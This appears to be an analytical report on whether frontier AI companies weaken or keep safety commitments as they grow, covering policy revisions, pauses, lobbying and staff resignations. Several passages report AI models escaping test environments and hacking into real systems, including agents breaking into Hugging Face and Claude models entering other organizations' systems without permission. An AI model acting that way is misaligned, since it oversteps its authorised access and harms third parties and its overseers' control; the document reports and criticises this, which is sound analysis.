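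The harshest criticism concerned trust. In a reply to Karnofsky's post, Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them like Ulysses tied to the mast. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for this impression, but noted that the company could always revise the policy. Habryka agreed that the old policy was unworkable, and thought Anthropic should never have published it. Mowshowitz credited the company with admitting the change before it broke the old rules, but argued that it had still broken promises people had relied on.

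Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, so the person who led the rewrite had not been there when the company made the promise.

### Later amendments and a threshold met

Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July 2026. In the table, revenue is the approximate yearly rate at the time.

| Version | Revenue | Weaker | Stronger | Only clearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | $0.1 billion | – | Promise to pause if safeguards are not ready | – |
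| 2.0, October 2024 | Under $1 billion | Wider escape clause, less frequent tests | AI research threshold, more reporting | Some definitions |
| 2.1, March 2025 | $2 billion | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for help to state weapons programs | Details of AI research thresholds |
| 2.2, May 2025 | $3 billion | Security standard excludes more insiders | – | – |
| 3.0, February 2026 | $14 billion | No promise to pause, strictest security only recommended | Risk Reports, Roadmap, some outside review | Which promises depend on rivals |
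| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | $46 billion | Fewer staff see full Risk Reports | More power for the trust, disclosure of redactions | Freedom to pause voluntarily |

The most useful of these amendments came in late April, when Anthropic let the trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.1 had already clarified that the company could pause even when the policy did not require it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps this wording and adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, without promising to pause.

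Some revisions are hard to classify. In May, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The threshold is now harder to reach in one respect, because a model has to replace scarce world-class experts instead of only helping a team significantly. It is easier to reach in another, because the harm has to be only comparable to COVID-19 instead of far worse.

The policy's changelog explicitly links only one revision to growth. From July, Anthropic had to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. Everyone else with that clearance gets a minimally redacted version. Anthropic explained that some information was too sensitive to spread widely, especially as the company kept growing. The company's size has therefore directly reduced the number of employees who can check whether it has left something important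 out.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The threshold requires that AI capabilities improve at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, and that the trend point to even faster progress. In July, Anthropic had specified that a constant rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have slowed without AI.

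Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it. When estimates are this close, a small change in the definition can determine whether a commitment applies.

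Version 3.0 had replaced two earlier thresholds for AI research with one, which matched Anthropic's previous measure for the higher of the two. Under the old policy, Karnofsky writes, people generally understood that reaching the higher threshold would require protecting model weights from state-backed theft, and the company had promised to pause if it could not comply. Under the new policy, reaching the threshold mainly requires research, monitoring and disclosure. Anthropic dropped the promise less than nine months before it said it had met a similar threshold. The comparison is rough because the definitions have since changed, but this is the clearest case of a company weakening an if-then commitment as its trigger approached. This case doesn't show whether growth, competition or experience with the old rules caused the change.

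The announcement appeared in an amended prospectus. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The original prospectus had warned that the company might notice faster progress only after it had happened. A week later, Anthropic added that this had already occurred. Securities law may have led Anthropic to disclose more here than its voluntary policy did.

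Anthropic has also met some of its nonbinding goals. In October 2026, it finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The system was meant to match or outperform all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027.

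Anthropic made a stronger commitment outside the RSP. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it said it would bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. Amodei wrote in November that this work had begun and that Anthropic had committed to it unilaterally. The company made this promise when it was larger than ever, which supports the deferral claim. However, the promise gives outsiders more information without giving them the power to delay a model.

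### OpenAI's Charter, computing pledge and frameworks

In 2018, OpenAI was a nonprofit research laboratory with no major product to sell. It promised in its Charter that year that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

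OpenAI has never stopped competing with a rival to assist it, as its 2018 charter promises to do in some circumstances. That alone doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the promise, because it decides whether a rival's values and prospects qualify. The biggest change is in how much people would lose if OpenAI kept the promise. Leaving the race in 2018 would have disappointed some donors and researchers, whereas leaving now could destroy most of the value of investors' and employees' stakes in the company. The promise has therefore become much less believable, even though its wording hasn't changed.

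In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to its Superalignment team, spread over four years. The pledge committed a specific share of a scarce resource, but OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. Fortune reported in 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received the promised amount and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power.

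Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, growth would have shrunk it as a share of the company's computing power. Suppose the company had secured 100 units by mid-2023 and owed the team 20. If its total later grew to 1,000 units, those 20 would be 2 percent. A pledge of 20 percent of all future computing power would have grown with the company, as contributions to the Save More Tomorrow pension plan rose with employees' pay.

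OpenAI published its main policy on catastrophic risk, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. The company promised not to release a model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards, and to stop developing one whose risk remained "critical". In the April 2025 version, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

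This clause weakened the framework, but its conditions have some value. A company that has to announce exceptions will probably make fewer of them than one that can do so quietly.

OpenAI tightened its rules in late 2026, after a safety incident led it to pause training. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It also required one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before public release. These rules are stronger because they cover dangers inside the company as well as from released products. The timing suggests that the incident influenced the change more than the company's size did.

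### Google's framework and the spread of clauses about rivals

Google was already one of the world's largest companies when it made its first major AI commitments, so its record shows what an established company promises. In 2018, thousands of employees protested its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google responded with AI principles that ruled out using AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

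In February 2025, Google removed that list. The new principles promise human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, which leaves room for military work. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, justified the change by citing global competition over AI and arguing that democracies should lead. Google's parent company had increased its revenue from about $137 billion in 2018 to about $350 billion in 2024, so Google did not need weapons contracts to survive.

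Google's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, has become more detailed. It describes dangerous capabilities and the security and release safeguards each one calls for. A revision in February 2025 added recommended security levels and an approach to handling AI that deliberately deceives people, and another in September covered harmful manipulation and models that might resist shutdown. But in the February revision, Google also stated that some safeguards make sense only if the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption may depend on what others do.

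Between October 2024 and April 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all made ordinary competition a reason to relax their safety commitments. At the time, Anthropic earned less than $1 billion a year and Google earned several hundred times as much. Growth alone doesn't explain such similar changes well. They more likely reflect shared pressure from competition and from the political climate in Washington. But the similarity also counts against the deferral claim, because Google, which had by far the most money, did not offer to act alone either.

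### Whether larger or older companies keep their word

In 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments to test models before release and protect model weights. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83 percent.

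The first seven companies averaged 69 percent, the next eight about 45 percent, and Apple scored 13 percent. Size and age alone don't explain the differences, since Apple is older than almost all the others and much larger than OpenAI. Companies that build the most advanced models did better, perhaps because journalists and governments watch them more closely. The companies also had different amounts of time to comply.

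The score for protecting model weights was the lowest, at an average of 17 percent, and 11 companies got zero. Some of them may have had good security but scored low because they kept it secret. A company that publishes a great deal, however, gets credit for measures that may not work.

For its AI Safety Index, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asks independent experts to grade companies on a broader range of evidence. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while Meta and the Chinese technology company Alibaba did much worse. Large, long-established technology companies therefore did not reliably beat younger AI specialists, though xAI, which is also young, got a D. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent AI from escaping human control or causing a similar disaster.

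Growth looks better when each company is compared with its own past. Between December 2024 and December 2025, Anthropic's grade rose from C to C+, OpenAI's from D+ to C+ and Google DeepMind's from D+ to C, while all three companies grew. But the graders changed some of their criteria, and companies had learned what the graders wanted to see, so a better grade does not necessarily mean that a company gave up more for safety.

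### When wording and conduct differ

A company can behave better than its weakened policy requires. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up, nine months after it dropped its promise to pause. Mowshowitz had written in the spring that he would publicly admit he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period despite significant harm to itself.

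Strict wording can also make conduct worse. If crossing a threshold would force a company to stop selling its best model, the model's assessors are under pressure to find that it has not crossed the threshold. They may be more honest under a looser rule that requires only disclosure. Karnofsky's argument is strongest on this point, because the evidence about dangerous capabilities is often ambiguous enough to support either conclusion.

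Companies can also follow strongly worded commitments poorly, as OpenAI did with its computing pledge. Google agreed in 2023 to publish safety information about significant new models, but in March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public weeks before publishing a safety report. Google described the release as experimental. The delay was short, but outsiders could not check the model's safety when people first began using it.

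The wording of a safety commitment matters because outsiders must decide whether to trust a company before they can see what it does. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for its Responsible Scaling Policy can propose changes to the policy, and the board can approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The policy is useful for organizing work and exposing failures, but it does not bind the company, which can rewrite a promise that becomes too burdensome.

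Laws could make such promises harder to abandon, but they might also make companies promise less. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company that faces penalties for breaking its own rules has a reason to write rules it can easily keep. Anthropic now handles its legal duties in a separate compliance framework, so it can set more ambitious goals in the RSP, though it can also change those goals.

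## Safety measures that cost AI companies money, time or position

Companies usually announce their own sacrifices for safety, and safety is often not the only reason for them. A company may have delayed a product because it wasn't ready, or turned down a contract because it was unpopular with staff. Outsiders can check the length of a delay, and sometimes the size of the loss, more easily than the company's motive.

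Anthropic made one of its largest sacrifices before it had any products on the market. It had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but didn't release it until March 2023, partly because it did not want to set off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT before then and has had far more users ever since. Caution may not have been the only reason for the delay, since Anthropic also wanted to test the model further and a small laboratory could hardly have served millions of people.

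### The limited release of Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. It gave access only to selected organizations, so they could repair important systems before attackers had similar tools. In a June essay, Amodei wrote that the model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". A newer version, Mythos 5.2, was publicly available by November 9 (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), so the delay in public release lasted seven months at most.

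During that time, Anthropic gave up sales of its best model to most of its customers, although it kept selling older models. Other motives may have played a part. A large model is expensive to run, and chips were scarce. If criminals had used Mythos to break into a bank, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and probably government intervention. The restricted release was also good publicity. Mowshowitz agrees that the sacrifices Amodei lists, including this delay, were substantial, but thinks that in several cases other considerations, some of them hidden from the public, left the company little choice. Still, no law required Anthropic to hold the model back.

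### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic had a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that fire without a human decision. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let a foreign adversary sabotage military systems. The Pentagon was still removing Claude seven months later, when the appeals court ruled in September.

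The whole contract was worth less than 1.5 percent of Anthropic's yearly revenue at the time. The label put far more revenue at risk, because thousands of companies that work for the Pentagon are also potential customers. But some employees might have left if Anthropic had given in, because many had joined for its principles. Amodei also argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, which is partly a judgment about the product.

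OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. It said the agreement ruled out the same uses, though critics doubted that the wording did. If OpenAI was right, Anthropic's refusal may have helped set a standard, even though Anthropic lost the business.

In the same week, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its RSP, which dropped its promise to pause. Its refusal had already shown that it was willing to lose a customer and the government's goodwill, but the refusal didn't slow its work on new models, and Anthropic would no longer promise to accept a delay. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* warned of a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen them again.

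### Pauses after models escaped their tests

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies got out of internal test environments, and that some hacked into real systems while pursuing a task. The most serious case was in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

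On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives a reward for success. Axios reported the pause alongside OpenAI's plan to rewrite its safety rules. The break-in probably prompted the pause, since it had happened only a month earlier.

The second pause, from September 20 to October 1, had a clearer trigger. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a research model had gained limited access to the internet. When frontier training resumed, it ran without a live internet connection.

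Anthropic also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported in early September in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The pause followed two incidents that became public in late July, one of which involved unauthorized actions by Claude Mythos 5. By the end of September, the company had disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems without permission, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

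All three pauses delayed the companies' work, but a company whose model has just broken out also has a practical reason to pause, because it has to find the security flaw before the model uses it again. Further break-ins could also lead to lawsuits and new laws. The pauses are therefore better evidence that companies react to accidents than that they give up time to prevent them. OpenAI may also have missed a chance to act earlier. According to Basu, the New York Times reported during the second pause that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the hacking began.

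On the day of that report, Altman said OpenAI would postpone its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The sacrifice was small, because the company could still raise money from private investors.

### What Anthropic paused in November

Amodei's essay of November 30 announced several measures, which some news reports ran together:

- Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of building a model.
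- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the software that detects attempts at misuse. This pause had no fixed end.
- It limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and improved its monitoring.
- It promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make future models more capable.

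Research and development did not stop. Rojas points to a footnote in which Amodei says smaller-scale work continues and will let the company "make up some (but far from all) of the delay". Customers also kept access to every existing model.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the pretraining delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to safety and security work. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Amodei also said the delay had helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

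Estimates of the cost vary widely. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter. If all of that growth depended on new models and the company recovered none of the lost time, a six-week delay would reduce its later revenue by about 16 percent, or nearly $4 billion in a quarter when it would otherwise have earned $24 billion.

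The true loss is probably much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can start the postponed run with better methods. By this estimate, the delay barely weakens Anthropic's position and gives the world little extra time. Moving more than 100 skilled people may matter more, because it shifts effort from building new models to safety.

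Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 percent that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The gain of $14.57 a share added about $3.5 billion to the value of each founder's holding. But Nolan also reports rumors over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, so investors may have been reacting to those instead. The rise is a reason to doubt that a stock market listing makes safety delays impossible, but it also makes this delay look less like a financial sacrifice.

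### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

The table lists Calvin's nine items beside the costly safety measures that, according to Amodei's reply, Anthropic had taken in the past year. Both lists follow Mowshowitz's summary, and items in the same row are unrelated.

| Amodei's list | Calvin's list |
|---|---|
| Support for SB 53 | A team to design its own chips |
| Strict filters against help with biological weapons | Deals for $500 billion of computing power |
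| The delay to Mythos | Claude "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks |
| An essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Heavy spending of computing power to speed up AI research |
| The dispute with the Pentagon | RSP 3.0, without a unilateral promise to slow down or stop |
| Support for export controls | A weaker compliance framework, with nothing binding on internal use of models |
| No sales to companies based in China | A letter to Congress that blamed hacking by Claude on misconfigured tests |
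| Detailed safety reports | The remark about safety "from second place" |
| A gift of 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund | A draft federal bill that would override much state law |

Amodei conceded that a critic could find an ulterior motive for everything on his list. It is more useful to judge each item by what the company lost and whether its rivals lost it too. A company loses almost nothing by publishing an essay. SB 53 binds every large developer in California, and export controls hold back Chinese competitors, so neither puts Anthropic at much of a disadvantage, although both made it enemies.

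The filters against biological weapons are stronger evidence. They use computing power on every conversation they check, so Anthropic pays more for them as it gains customers. They also sometimes block scientists with legitimate questions. Amodei wrote that Anthropic adopted strict filters because trials had produced worrying results and because it had caught what looked like real attempts at misuse.

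The gift of stock costs the most money. At Anthropic's initial market value of $1.5 trillion, 5 percent of the company would be worth $75 billion. But the gift does not delay any model or make one safer.

The chip team and the computing deals on Calvin's list are signs of growth, which show the pressures on Anthropic but not how it responds to them. The two items about AI research are more relevant, because Amodei himself wants limits on using AI to build better AI. He replied that these activities were ordinary business and predated his call for a slower pace. That is a fair defense of decisions made before September, but Anthropic still had no rule of its own against immediately using a new model for such research, and it announced the 14-day wait only at the end of November.

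The letter to Congress described the hacking as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but Anthropic later backed away from this description. A company may judge its own accidents too leniently, as Tenbrunsel and colleagues' theory would suggest. Amodei took responsibility for the letter, the draft bill and the remark about second place, but he defended the changes to Anthropic's safety policies as necessary for flexibility.

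### The MisAnthropic Statement

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and others published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, has quietly weakened its pledges, and has lobbied for rules that serve its own interests.

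By November 24 the statement had more than 1,000 signatures, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories include leaders of groups that want to pause AI, but also Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of faster development. A few, such as xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, have built AI companies themselves. People with such different views can agree that Anthropic's image is misleading and still disagree about what the company should do instead.

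The first charge is accurate in substance. Amodei described the same tension in November, writing that being ahead gives Anthropic more power to pull others upward but "also accelerates the field". The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges is also correct, but "quietly" is only partly fair. Anthropic explained RSP 3.0 at length, whereas it disclosed in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated research.

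The statement's main contribution is the argument that a reputation for safety is a commercial asset. If so, some of Anthropic's sacrifices are offset by commercial gains, and the company has a reason to prefer visible ones. The statement contains no new evidence about Anthropic's conduct and no argument that rival companies are safer.

### Influence on lawmakers

Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed in 2025, and that others weakened it. In 2024, the company had asked for changes that softened SB 1047, a stricter California bill, and then supported it only cautiously before the governor vetoed it. Anthropic grew several times larger between the two bills and became more willing to back regulation, as expected if the deferral claim is true. But SB 53 was also easier to support, because it was milder and Anthropic already did most of what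 it required.

Anthropic had grown much larger by the autumn of 2026, when its draft of a federal bill leaked. Calvin said the draft had good provisions but seemed to make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. It also included language apparently meant to stop states from blocking one. Mowshowitz described the draft as stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, the bill it was based on.

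Amodei took a different position on November 30, writing that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor that states could exceed in most areas. He wrote that the government should be able to block releases and internal training if the risk to the public was unacceptable, and he opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed with him about state law and liability.

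Criticism may have caused the change, which came about a month after Amodei admitted that the company had mishandled the draft. The midterm elections on November 3 may also have contributed. Voters angry about AI and data centers had influenced the elections, and Johnson writes that the leader of the incoming Democratic majority in the House had named AI regulation as a top priority. If the company expected stricter laws, it had less to lose by asking for them.

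### The White House Accord

The White House Accord of September 29 is the most likely case of Anthropic's example changing the whole industry. Earlier that month, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He proposed that companies bring in outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee, and Anthropic committed to do this unilaterally. Less than three weeks later, the accord called for an independent external auditor or evaluator at every signatory.

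An auditor who occasionally checks whether controls work may see much less than an evaluator who works inside the company every day, but Amodei writes that the accord advocated "similar steps". The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Trump called the accord morally binding.

The companies have since set deadlines of December 31 for hiring outside auditors and dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). If Meta and xAI, which have had poor safety grades, give auditors real access, an expensive practice will have spread across the industry within months.

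It would still be hard to credit Anthropic's size for the safety pact, because all the signatories had just seen a series of hacking incidents and President Trump had asked them to sign. Wealth can also buy influence for other purposes. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The industry can use that kind of access to ask for strict rules or to avoid them.

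Amodei describes a kind of influence that depends less on a company's size than his reply to Calvin suggested. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz worries that some candidates may name the practice mainly because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Amodei also says in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead, which largely contradicts the claim that nobody can do safety from second place.

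### Common rules and unilateral restraint

A company that asks for a common rule gives up nothing unless the rule passes. If it passes, rivals must also slow down, so a company at the frontier may keep its position. It would still lose revenue, and Anthropic would have to keep paying for its computing power. But the request alone is weak evidence that a company is willing to give up money, time or position.

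In June 2026, Anthropic declined to pause alone. According to Quartz (2026), it argued that a pause by one company would only change who led the field. A credible slowdown would need several leading companies in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and check on each other. But AI training is easy to hide, so a company that cheated could take the lead.

The following month, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports the objection that the industry was asking the government to stop work that the companies could in theory stop themselves.

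Amodei's November essay makes it possible to compare what he wants from everyone with what Anthropic does alone.

| Measure | Proposed for every company | Anthropic alone |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend | 14 days, as an experiment |
| Outside evaluators with roughly an employee's access | A legal requirement | METR, SecureBio and Accenture already work inside the company |
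| Limits on training and release | A ban at set capability levels unless safety and security keep up | Delays that the company sets and ends itself |
| Government power to block a model | Yes, through a defined process | No equivalent |

Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own, which is 16 to 23 percent of the 60 to 90 days Amodei thinks everyone should wait together. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout a period of very rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months.

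Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from a loss of control, in which case six such waits would delay that loss by 84 days. In his view, a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do.

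A less damning explanation for the gap is that, in most of the models of AI races, a company that slows down alone loses ground to rivals that slow down only partly or not at all. Even a sincere company would therefore accept more restraint under a common rule. But this explanation also counts against the deferral claim, because growth was supposed to give Anthropic either enough of a lead to slow down alone or enough leverage to get others to slow down too. On its most important measure, Anthropic has so far accepted about a fifth of the restraint it recommends, and there is no common rule.

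On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Companies would raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. Four days later, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published his company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that companies could easily game the measure.

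OpenAI had come closer to Anthropic's position, and Amodei had already written in June that it was encouraging to see other companies "come around". However, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has stopped supporting export controls. The new proposal also asks for an agreement but does not commit OpenAI to any limit if the agreement fails.

### Whether costly acts became more common

Counting delays over time gives a rough idea of whether AI companies became more willing to give up time as they grew.

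| Period | What the company held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI: the full version of GPT-2, an early language model | 9 months |
| 2022–2023 | Anthropic: the first Claude | More than 6 months |
| 2022–2023 | OpenAI: GPT-4, during safety work | About 6 months |
| 2026 | Anthropic: general access to Mythos | Up to 7 months |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic: training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
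| August 2026 | OpenAI: some reinforcement learning | 2 weeks |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| November 2026 onward | Anthropic: its next pretraining run | At least 6 weeks |

Delays became more frequent in 2026, but most were much shorter than the early ones. Few comparable delays occurred in the years between, when both companies grew very fast. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving safety testers only days with new models, compared with months for GPT-4. If growth steadily strengthened or weakened companies' willingness to wait, we would expect a steadier trend.

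The lengths of the delays are also hard to compare, because models now improve more in a week than they used to. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks. At that rate, a six-week delay gives up as much progress as a delay of about three months would have before. Companies may also have kept quiet about short pauses when fewer people were watching them.

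Both the danger from AI and the public pressure on AI companies rose in 2026. Three of the year's five delays followed incidents. In a September poll reported by The Straits Times, 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent favored slowing AI development. Nolan reported that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

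A comparison with Google and Meta helps to separate these pressures from growth. Both are much older and richer than Anthropic and OpenAI, and Johnson includes both among the companies whose models escaped from tests that summer. Yet OpenAI was the first leading AI company to disclose a pause, and Anthropic was the second, in September. Google and Meta may have had less serious incidents, or may have paused without saying so.

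Anthropic's revenue had grown more than a hundredfold since 2023 without any publicly known pause in training, and in June 2026 the company still argued against pausing on its own. It then paused or delayed training twice within about five months, while its revenue grew by roughly half. The hacking incidents and the faster progress of its models explain this sudden change better than the additional revenue does.

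The November delay is still the best evidence for the deferral claim in either company's conduct. Anthropic had just raised more money than ever, no law required it to wait, and it said no incident had forced it to. Its wealth may have made the decision easier even if something else prompted it. The decision also came in the same month as the election, METR's findings and the MisAnthropic Statement, so outsiders can't tell how much each influenced it.

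## What employees and former employees report

Employees can see what outsiders can't, such as which tests a company skipped before a launch and who objected. But they choose whether to speak, and most never do. Many who do speak talk mainly about how dangerous AI is. Accounts of whether a company gave safety more or less weight as it grew are more relevant to the deferral claim.

### Two resignations from OpenAI

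Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. In a post quoted by Fortune (2024), he wrote that OpenAI's safety culture had in recent years "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time, and his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

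Leike joined OpenAI in early 2021, so he knew the company before and after ChatGPT made it famous. But he led a team that competed with product teams for chips, and people who lose that competition tend to think their employer has the wrong priorities. He joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, so he evidently didn't think every frontier company had the same problem.

David Robinson left OpenAI by early October 2026, after three and a half years. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, releasing products, looking for problems and improving its safeguards. He wrote that this approach guarantees periodic failures and that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable",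 as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

Robinson mainly objects that OpenAI kept using a method that suited weaker models, and he described his former colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices. If he is right, a company can become less safe as it grows even if its employees care as much about safety as before. It would have to make ever larger sacrifices just to keep the risk from rising.

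Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. It also said it was keeping its models from becoming more capable than it could safely manage. That same week, it had shelved the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it failed the company's own safety tests. Robinson had written that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next", but the decision to shelve Astra is good evidence that the company's tests could still stop a launch.

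### Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

Jacob Coxon spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, writing that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes for civilization. Anthropic's staff understood the danger, he wrote, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would be as responsible. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate under so much competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

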